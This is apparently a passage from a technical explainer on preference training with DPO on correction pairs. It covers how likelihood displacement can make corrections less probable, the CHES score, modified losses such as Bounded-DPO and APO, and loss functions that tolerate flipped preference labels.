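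The loss doesn't push the opening down directly either. It moves as a side effect, because the same parameters produce every word. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small training step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which has these effects:

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \text{change in margin} \;\propto\; \|g_w - g_l\|^2$$

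The margin cannot fall, because a squared length is never negative. But the correction becomes less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$, the overlap between the gradients, exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Two responses that share most of their words tend to have similar gradients, so these two quantities are nearly equal, and a small difference between them can decide whether the correction becomes more or less likely.

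Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, measured this overlap on UltraFeedback's test pairs with an SFT-trained Llama 3 8B model and found it was positive in 71.4% of them. The two responses in each pair are separate attempts at the prompt, so the share is probably higher when one response is a correction of the other.

The first-order formula also suggests why displacement may set in late. A token that the model finds improbable usually produces a larger gradient. At first the correction is the less likely response, so its gradient should be larger and its probability should rise. As training makes the original improbable, the original's gradient grows, and the correction's probability can start to fall. This fits what D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw on held-out pairs from all four of their datasets, where the implicit rewards under DPO were high at first and low for the rest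 of training. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that work with images and text, the chosen reward also rises briefly under DPO and then declines, markedly after step 1,000 in one comparison. A check made early in training could miss the decline.

### Preferring No to Never

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with short responses and a small dataset. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and can be answered in one token. After one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

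| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None |

The fall in the last row was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes", such as the lower-case form. The damage came from pairs whose two tokens meant nearly the same thing.

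This happens because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has its own list, the unembedding $W_z$, and the token's score is the dot product $W_z \cdot h$. When DPO trains on a single-token pair, it moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. Every other token's score then changes in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$.

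Suppose each unembedding is a single number on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with Never at −2, No at −1 and Yes at +1. Subtracting Never from No gives +1, which points towards Yes. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the scores of Never, No and Yes by −2, −1 and +1. If their probabilities were 10%, 60% and 30% before the step, they are about 1%, 21% and 78% after it. The step raises No from 6 times as likely as Never to 16 times, as DPO is meant to do, but the model now usually answers Yes.

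Training also changes the unembeddings, which raises the chosen token's score, so displacement occurs only when the movement of $h$ outweighs this effect. Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the difference between the unembeddings of two similar tokens can still point away from what they have in common.

The first changed word of a correction is like these one-token answers, because the same text precedes it in both versions. If a model represented years along a line, training it to prefer 1869 to 1859 would raise the likelihood of 1879 even more than that of 1869. Training may do less harm to corrections because they usually start out improbable, whereas SFT had already made the chosen tokens in this experiment very likely, leaving them little room to rise.

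### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. They derived a measure of how strongly a pair should cause displacement, the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k^{w},\; \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

$h_k^w$ is the hidden embedding just before the $k$-th token of the chosen response, and $h_{k'}^l$ is the same for the rejected one. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The score has the form of the gradient formula above with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The first term measures how much training on the rejected response lowers the probability of the chosen one, and the second measures how much training on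 the chosen response raises it. A higher score means more displacement.

Suppose the correction has 20 tokens and the average inner product between two of its embeddings is 0.5. The second term is then 20 × 20 × 0.5 = 200. If the original is a quite different 20-token answer, and the average inner product between the two responses is 0.3, the first term is 120 and the score is −80. If the original differs by one word and the average is 0.49, the first term is 196 and the score is −4, so a light edit is much riskier than a different answer of the same length. If the original is a quite different 40-token answer and the average is still 0.3, the first term is 240 and the score is +40, the highest of the three.

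Length affects the score this much because nearly all of the inner products are positive, more than 99% of them for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. By this score, a correction that cuts padding is at greater risk of losing probability than one that adds an explanation. This complicates asking revisers to shorten answers so that the model doesn't learn to write longer ones. Dividing each term by the number of token pairs in its sum changes the three scores to −0.2, −0.01 and −0.2, which makes the light edit the riskiest.

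To test the score, Razin and colleagues took 512 pairs at each of five points in the CHES ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the amount of displacement perfectly for every model. Training on the low-scoring groups made the chosen responses more likely. Two other measures failed this test, including edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other. Training on groups with few edits usually made the chosen responses more likely.

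That result is somewhat reassuring for developers who make small corrections, though UltraFeedback's pairs are not edits of one answer. Computing CHES takes only one pass of the model over the data and no training, so a developer can check a correction set directly.

### A model that learned to refuse less

The most harmful case in the paper involves safety training. Razin and colleagues gave Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge classified each as a refusal or a non-refusal. When only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response in the preference pair. Otherwise, a reward model's scores determined the choice.

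DPO training reduced the models' refusals, although it was meant to increase them. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on new prompts. Both models already refused most requests before training, so in more than 70% of the pairs DPO trained them to prefer one refusal to another. As in the No and Never example, probability moved from both responses towards the opposite answer, in this case complying with the request.

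Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall in refusal rates. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Filtering worked about as well when up to 15% of the pairs were kept, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Even keeping 15% means discarding 85% of the corrections, which would be hard to justify for a developer who had paid for every one.

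Most low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so a simpler rule that kept only those pairs might have worked nearly as well. Correcting a harmful answer to a refusal produces such a pair and should be fairly safe. The risk is greater when a reviser polishes refusals that were already acceptable.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found instead that one training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. When they took one step on many pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update meant for one response to change others too.

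The two results are compatible. Razin and colleagues report the largest fall over a whole training run, starting from chosen tokens that were already likely, and a first step is weak evidence of what happens over such a run. The theorem that Kim and colleagues offer in support also omits the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$, so under it displacement cannot occur on a single pair. But their experiment suggests that testing a few corrections in isolation won't show how a full set will behave.

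Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why the DPO loss permits displacement. DPO is derived with a penalty for moving away from the reference model on any possible response, but they prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the data. Under this weaker penalty, if some response outside the data is at least as good as those in it, the best policy gives each response in the data at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This condition nearly always holds, because a right answer can be phrased in so many ways. The DPO loss has other solutions, so training may not reach this one, but minimising the loss doesn't rule it out.

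They also followed individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons against the untrained one after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their beta was only 0.01, which lets the model move very far from the untrained one, so these figures are probably worse than most developers would see. Still, a drop in the probability of the chosen responses during the first pass is a good reason to stop training.

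*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related explanation. The implicit rewards don't have to be consistent with probabilities that sum to one over unseen responses, and the resulting displacement is concentrated on a few tokens with very low probability. The paper proposes an extra term that conserves the total probability of the two responses in a pair. In the Suez pair, the original has nearly all of that total, so if it lost its share, the correction's log-probability would have to rise from −40 to about −30 to compensate.

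### Changing the loss

Most remedies change the loss so that it depends on the correction's own probability as well as the margin. In the next table, $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the correction and the original. The last three columns give the loss for the three rows of the first table, with $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 5$ for DPO-Positive, $f = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ for Bounded-DPO.

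| Method | Loss for one pair | Before training | Correction rises | Correction falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DPO plus SFT term | $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w)$ | 40.69 | 36.22 | 46.22 |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$ | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| Bounded-DPO | $-\log \sigma\big(r_w - \beta \log(\lambda e^{r_l/\beta} + 1 - \lambda)\big)$ | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
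| DPO-Shift | $-\log \sigma(r_w - f\, r_l)$ | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| APO-zero | $-\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$ | 0 | −0.33 | −0.24 |
| APO-down | $\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ | 0 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

The outcome in which the correction becomes less likely has a higher loss than the model had before training if the method is DPO with an SFT term, DPO-Positive or Bounded-DPO. With DPO-Shift and APO-zero, that outcome still has a lower loss than before training, but not as low as the outcome in which the correction becomes more likely.

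**Adding an SFT term** is the most direct remedy. It raises the probability of every word in the correction, so it also protects the opening shared with the original. The weight $\alpha$ is hard to choose. With the settings in the table, DPO pushes the correction up with a weight of 0.05 at the first step, and the SFT term does so with a weight of 1. DPO's weight then shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT term's weight stays the same. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for several values of $\alpha$. At 0.01 or 0.1 the loss behaved much like plain DPO, and at 10 it drew the model far from the reference. When a correction changes only one word, nearly all of the SFT term's effect goes to words that the original already contained.

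**DPO-Positive**, a 2024 method, subtracts a penalty from the margin once the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the example, any $\lambda$ above 1.4/0.6, or about 2.3, makes the loss higher than before training. But the penalty depends on the probability of the whole response, so if the date gains 3 and the opening loses 3, no penalty applies. Cho and colleagues write that DPO-Positive stops the chosen response's probability from falling but does little to raise it. In a small artificial task with four possible responses to each prompt, both DPO and DPO-Positive still made some responses outside the data more likely.

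**Bounded-DPO**, Cho and colleagues' own method, limits how much the loss can improve just by making the original less likely. It replaces the original's probability under the trained model with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's, weighted $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. The mixture never falls below $1 - \lambda$ times the reference probability, however improbable the original becomes. With beta at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, lowering the original's probability can add at most 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the margin, so any further increase has to come from making the correction more likely.

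When training on a single pair, this limits how far the correction's log-probability can fall. As long as the loss stays below its starting value, the margin is positive, so the log-probability can't have fallen by more than $\log \frac{1}{1-\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a log-probability of −40 could fall only to about −40.7. With many pairs, the average loss can improve while one correction's log-probability falls by more than this limit.

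Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with four of these losses. The scores are for IFEval and GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO plus SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO has the best score in each column, but the differences are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. The effect on probabilities was much clearer. When they trained the smaller model for 100 passes on 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probability of both responses, while the other three losses raised the probability of the chosen one. The SFT term drove the chosen response's probability towards 100%, a sign of memorisation.

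**DPO-Shift**, by Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. The shared opening then no longer cancels exactly, and its words receive a small upward push proportional to $1 - f$, so the method is a mild form of SFT on the text the two responses share. Yang and colleagues prove that, compared with DPO, one step changes the chosen response's log-probability by $1 - f$ times a quantity that has the same sign as the gradient overlap. When the overlap is positive, a smaller $f$ helps the correction more but usually narrows the margin. They recommend keeping $f$ close to 1, either fixed or changing gradually during training.

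**APO-zero and APO-down.** D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that a developer should first decide whether training should make the chosen response more or less likely. APO-zero makes it more likely, while APO-down makes both responses less likely and lowers the rejected one further. These effects weaken as the implicit rewards move away from zero, which limits how much either loss can change the likelihoods.

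APO-zero suits corrections that are better than what the model normally writes, while APO-down suits corrections that are better than the original but still worse than what the model normally writes. The experiments fit this advice. After training on answers mostly from models weaker than Llama, the best checkpoint gained 2.70 points on the June questions with APO-down and 0.80 with APO-zero. Training on GPT-4-turbo's revisions with APO-down lowered the average score by 5.22 points. A correction set may well contain both kinds, so using one loss for the whole set could be wrong for many pairs.

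Two methods from 2026 also reduce the incentive to keep lowering the original response's probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push on a rejected response depending on the current probabilities of the pair. Pipano and colleagues propose SquaredPO, a loss that multiplies each implicit reward by the ratio of the reference probability to the current one. With this loss, only 4.21% of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass kept falling, and the win rate against the untrained model stayed near 51% for four passes.

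The chosen responses still lost some probability under SquaredPO, and the method may work largely because it stops early. At the beta used, 0.01, a fall of 5 in the original response's log-probability produces a margin of about 7.4, where the gradient has almost vanished. DPO would need a fall of 740 to reach the same margin. Comparing SquaredPO with DPO at a larger beta would show how much of the benefit comes from stopping early.

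### SFT before DPO

Another approach is to make responses like the corrections more likely before DPO begins. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained small models on solutions saved from a larger model's reinforcement learning. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions worked well for most of the small models but barely improved Gemma-2-2B, which gave the chosen solutions very low probability. Adding SFT before DPO, on problems the larger model always solved, raised Gemma's accuracy on the competition problems in MATH500 from 4.3% to 17.1%. For models that already gave the chosen solutions a fair probability, SFT changed the result by at most three points in either direction.

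This suggests that running SFT before DPO is worth trying when corrections are long and unlike the model's own writing, but unnecessary for light edits. The result is weak evidence about displacement, because Tiwari and colleagues compare accuracies, not the probabilities of the chosen solutions before and after DPO. The models in the No and Never experiment had also been trained with SFT on the chosen tokens, and those tokens still lost probability. For Gemma, SFT alone on the correct solutions to which it assigned the highest probability scored even higher than SFT followed by DPO, by 4.7 points in one setting and 1.1 in another.

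### Giving more weight to the edited words

Because a correction is made from the original, a program can find the words that changed and give them more weight. RLHF-V, a 2023 method for models that describe images, does this with human corrections of invented details. It replaces the log-probability of each response with a weighted average over tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n_u + \gamma n_c}\Big(\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p_k + \gamma \sum_{\text{changed}} \log p_k\Big)$$

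Here $p_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token, $n_u$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of unchanged and changed tokens, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. If one token in 20 has changed and $\gamma$ is 5, that token's share of the weight rises from 5% to 21%.

Step-DPO, from 2024, applies a similar idea to mathematical reasoning. It finds the first wrong step in a solution, moves all the correct steps before it into the prompt, and compares only the wrong step with a right one. This changes training because the pair leaves out everything after the first wrong step, so the model no longer learns from text that merely follows from the mistake. Moving the earlier steps into the prompt has no effect on an ordinary DPO loss, since the terms for a shared opening cancel.

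Both methods focus the training signal on the mistake, but neither prevents displacement. The loss still depends only on a difference between the two responses, and at the first changed word the model has the same hidden embedding for both. One untested option is to add an SFT term for only the changed words. For the Suez pair, this would raise the probability of "1869" after "opened in" without training the model to copy the rest of its own answer.

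### Small edits or distinct responses?

Advice on how much the two responses in a pair should differ seems to conflict. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend minimal differences, so that the model learns from the improvement and not from irrelevant changes. Razin and colleagues recommend clearly distinct responses, so that the chosen response doesn't become less likely along with the rejected one. Both recommendations have evidence behind them, and they do conflict when a correction changes only one word.

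The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of similarity. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured shared words and character edits. Razin and colleagues found that similarity between hidden embeddings predicted displacement, while edit distance did not. A short edit that reverses the meaning, such as changing "it is safe to mix them" to "it is dangerous to mix them", may change the embeddings more than a long paraphrase does. Corrections to dates and names are harder to distinguish from the originals, since the right and wrong versions tend to occur in the same contexts.

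Risky pairs can also be kept. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still carry useful information even if they are unsuitable for a margin-based loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps such pairs in a curriculum, a planned order of training. On Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, its method, MixDPO, did better than DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term. For corrections, it therefore seems sensible to guard against displacement by adjusting the loss rather than by rewriting an answer just to make it look different.

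Displacement may also explain why plain DPO did so poorly on the CLAIR revisions in June while APO-zero did well. APO-zero, which raises the probability of the corrections, had the best average results, followed by DPO and then APO-down, as one would expect if lowering that probability did the harm. But this is only a hypothesis, because DPO's implicit rewards took a similar course on pairs of Llama's own answers, where DPO did nearly as well as APO-zero, and because APO-zero also differs from DPO in how quickly its gradients fade. One could test it fairly easily by training on the CLAIR pairs with DPO plus an SFT term, and by comparing the pairs' CHES scores with the changes in their probabilities.

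## Wrong labels and training losses that allow for them

Filtering a correction set with judges or reward models leaves some wrong labels. For example, the model may correctly say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and a reviser who confuses the opening with the start of digging may change the year to 1859. The label of this pair is *flipped* because the chosen response is the worse one, so DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong date.

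### What one reversed pair does to the gradient

A pair with its label reversed trains the model to prefer the worse response, and its weight in the gradient grows as the model learns to prefer the better one. A pair's weight in the DPO gradient is $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, where the margin is the implicit reward of the response labelled better minus that of the other response. If the better response leads by 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.12. With the label reversed, the margin is −2 and the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as much.

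When the labels are correct, this weighting usefully concentrates training on pairs the model still ranks wrongly. But a mislabelled pair looks like a pair the model has failed to learn. As training goes on, the correctly labelled pairs lose weight, and mislabelled pairs make up a growing share of the remaining weight.

When many pairs teach the same lesson, such as giving units with every measurement, the right labels can outvote the wrong ones. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the two sides balance when

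$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is the margin of the better response. It settles at 2.20 with 10% flips, 1.39 with 20% and 0.85 with 30%. The model still learns the right lesson, but less firmly.

When a fact appears in only one pair, no other pair can counteract a wrong label. If the only pair about the Suez Canal is reversed, for example, the model can memorise the wrong date. Random flips should therefore do less harm to general habits than to individual facts, which many corrections are meant to teach.

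### How much performance falls

The damage from wrong labels varies widely with the dataset and with how one measures it. *ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies found 20% to 40% noise in preference data, and cites a result in which a 10% increase in noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on two datasets with Pythia-1B, a small open model. They chose which labels to flip using a formula based on features of each pair, such as the lengths of its responses, rather than at random. In the table, accuracy is the share of new, correctly labelled pairs with a positive margin, and the win rate compares the trained model's responses with those of the SFT model it started from.

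| Flipped labels | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Accuracy falls steadily on both datasets as more labels are flipped, but win rates follow a different pattern. On UltraFeedback, a model trained with 40% flips barely distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones, yet it beat the SFT model almost as often as a model trained on the original labels did. The 0% model for UltraFeedback was trained on a larger set that still included pairs with nearly equal scores, so flips alone may not explain the first drop.

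On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the pairs was enough to make the model worse than before DPO. This result is more worrying for corrections, because correction pairs are built in much the same way as HH_Golden. Its chosen responses are better answers generated to replace those in an older dataset, so the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources. Xu and colleagues attribute the sharp fall to this difference. The calculation above doesn't predict such a large drop at 10%, but it assumes random flips. If the flipped pairs share recognisable features, the model can learn to prefer the worse response wherever those features occur.

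### Conservative and robust DPO

Two simple changes to the loss use an estimate of the flip rate. Write $L(m) = -\log \sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with margin $m$, so that $L(-m)$ is the loss with the label reversed. *Conservative DPO* (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the two:

$$L_{\text{cDPO}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

*Robust DPO* (rDPO), from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

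$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For a pair whose better response has a margin of 2, the plain loss is 0.127 if the label is right and 2.127 if it is flipped. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, the conservative loss on a right label is 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527, and the robust loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127) / 0.6 = −0.540. On a flipped label, the robust loss is 2.794. If 20% of labels are flipped, the robust loss averages 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, which equals the plain loss on a right label. Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, prove that this holds in general.

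The next table adds the weight in the gradient, using formulas from Xu and colleagues. A negative weight means the loss trains the model against the label.

| Loss | Loss, right label | Loss, flipped label | Weight, right label | Weight, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.527 | 1.727 | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| Robust DPO | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.45 | 1.21 |

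Conservative DPO is meant to prevent overconfidence, and it doesn't undo flipped labels. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, it stops widening a pair's margin at 1.39 and reduces any larger margin. Plain DPO on data with 20% random flips has the same average loss as conservative DPO on correct labels, for example 0.527 at a margin of 2. Using the conservative loss on the noisy data lowers the margin at which training settles from 1.39 to 0.75. Conservative DPO is useful mainly when the model would otherwise memorise individual labels, or when correct labels would let the margin grow without limit.

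Robust DPO is designed to recover, on average, the training signal of the correct labels. It pushes harder on every pair, including the flipped ones, and relies on correctly labelled pairs to cancel the extra push, which requires many pairs that teach the same thing. If a fact appears in only one pair and that pair is flipped, robust DPO pushes towards the wrong date with a weight of 1.21, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO. The weight on a pair also never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is one third here, so a model that can memorise its training pairs can lower the loss without limit.

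Robust DPO has done well in some experiments and poorly in others. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that it did significantly better than plain and conservative DPO, including with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In Xu and colleagues' test on HH_Golden with 10% of the labels flipped, robust DPO's win rate was 82.8%, against 57.0% for conservative DPO and 34.1% for plain DPO. But on UltraFeedback with 40% flipped, its accuracy was 47.7%, below plain DPO's 51.9% and slightly worse than guessing.

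### When the flip rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the flip rate, and the two losses respond differently to a wrong estimate of it. The table shows where the better response's margin settles, assuming that 20% of labels are randomly flipped and that many pairs teach the same lesson.

| Assumed flip rate | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain DPO) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.95 |
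| 20% | 0.75 | Grows without limit |
| 30% | 0.49 | Grows without limit |

With conservative DPO, assuming too high a rate of wrong labels weakens training without changing its direction, as long as the assumed rate is below 50%. Robust DPO leaves part of the noise uncorrected if the assumed rate is too low and overcorrects if it is too high. When it overcorrects, the average push towards a wider margin no longer fades. At an assumed rate of 30%, the weight of that push never falls below 0.25. As the assumed rate approaches 50%, robust DPO divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in the rate has a large effect.

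A developer can estimate the rate of reversed pairs in a correction set by having an expert check a random sample. If 20 of 100 pairs are reversed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. That is precise enough for conservative DPO, but robust DPO could undercorrect or overcorrect.

### Soft labels

A single flip rate treats every pair as equally likely to be mislabeled. If several people or judges have compared the responses, a developer can give each pair a *soft label*, $\hat p$, the estimated probability that the chosen response is better. When seven out of ten reviewers prefer the correction, $\hat p$ is 0.7. Conservative DPO can use $1-\hat p$ as the flip rate for that pair, and the pair's loss is then lowest at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

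*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes multiplying the margin by $2\hat p - 1$ before calculating the loss, a method called GDPO:

$$L_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,m\big)$$

At $\hat p = 0.5$, a pair has no effect under GDPO, whereas conservative DPO pulls its margin back to zero. On a dataset of plans for everyday activities, GDPO's responses won 85.5% of comparisons with those of a larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared with 83.2% for DPO and 76.0% for conservative DPO. Conservative DPO did worst even though it was the best of the three, on average, at predicting which response in a pair was better. The same judge model supplied the soft labels and compared the responses, so GDPO may partly have fitted the trained model to that judge's preferences.

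Soft labels also measure agreement among reviewers, and the majority can be wrong. If only three reviewers in ten know that the canal opened in 1869 and the others are misled by the 1859 date, the soft label favours the wrong answer. For a factual correction, recording which reviewer consulted a source is more useful than counting votes.

### Errors that cluster on hard prompts

Robust DPO assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. *RE-PO*, another method for noisy preferences, attributes wrong labels to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile feedback. Most of these would affect some pairs more than others. Revisers also fail unevenly, most often on hard prompts. A model that revises its own answers tends to repeat its mistakes, so collecting more of its corrections doesn't help.

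Suppose a correction set has an overall flip rate of 20%. Three quarters of the prompts are ordinary, and 5% of their labels are wrong. The rest are hard, and 65% of their labels are wrong. A developer who measures the overall rate accurately will set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If the pairs within each group concern the same behavior, and training on one group doesn't affect the other, the better response's margin settles as follows:

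| Loss | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.94 | −0.62 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.21 | −0.36 |
| Robust DPO | Grows without limit | −1.10 |

On the hard prompts, training with any of the three losses makes the model prefer the worse response. This preference is strongest with robust DPO, because it strengthens the preference that most labels in each group support, and most labels on the hard prompts are wrong. Conservative DPO does the least damage because it produces the weakest preferences on all prompts.

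A better loss can't solve this with the labels alone. If 65% of the labels in a group favour one kind of response, that kind may be better and 35% of the labels wrong, or it may be worse and 65% of them wrong. Deciding which is true requires outside evidence, such as a source document, an expert's check of some hard pairs, or knowledge the model gained elsewhere.

### A flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues' own method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. With $p = \sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference, the loss is

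$$L_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing this label, either because it is right or because it was flipped. In the earlier example, with $\varepsilon_x$ at 0.2, the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.09 if the label is right and 0.23 if it is flipped, which is about a quarter of the flipped label's weight in plain DPO. When a label strongly contradicts what the model has learned, its weight approaches zero, whereas in plain DPO it approaches 1. An estimated flip rate above 50% reverses the direction of training on that pair.

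A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, it uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. Training alternates between this estimator and the language model. The early stage of training helps the estimator, because neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels.

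With 40% of the preference labels flipped in HH_Golden, FA-DPO had an accuracy of 98.8% and a win rate of 78.6%, while plain DPO had 58.6% and 26.9%. With 40% flipped in UltraFeedback, a Llama 3.1 8B model had a win rate of 68.5% when trained with FA-DPO and 56.1% when trained with plain DPO.

The test behind these results was favourable, because Xu and colleagues also flipped the labels using a logistic model of such features, so the estimator had the right general form. They made the task harder by giving the estimator only the length features, but those were evidently enough. A reviser's factual errors may have little to do with length. Better features for corrections might be the subject, the reviser, the kind of change, and whether the reviser had a source.

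The theory has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip rates are accurate, and that the estimator finds the right flip rates if the language model's preferences are accurate, but neither condition holds when training starts.

### Reversing doubtful labels during training

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the model's own margins to decide, at each step, whether a label is right (*clean*), reversed (*flip*) or uninformative (*tie*). Their method, posterior label correction, begins with a short period of ordinary DPO. It then works as follows:

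1. For each pair, it calculates how many standard deviations the margin lies above or below a running average for the dataset. Call this $z$.
2. It turns $z$ into three weights that sum to 1. A high $z$ favours clean, a low one favours flip, and a value near zero raises the weight of tie.
3. It mixes three losses in those proportions: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.
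4. It combines the mixture with the ordinary DPO loss, relying more on the mixture when one of the three weights dominates.

The method needs no extra model and takes no longer than DPO. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%. Robust DPO came second with 55.5%, mostly because of a score of 78.9% on HH-Golden. That dataset was designed so that the chosen responses are clearly better than the rejected ones, so it probably contains few wrong labels. Robust DPO may have done well there simply because it trains the model more strongly to prefer the chosen responses.

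Cho and colleagues also flipped labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained by DPO on the original labels. The win rates are for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts.

| Method | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

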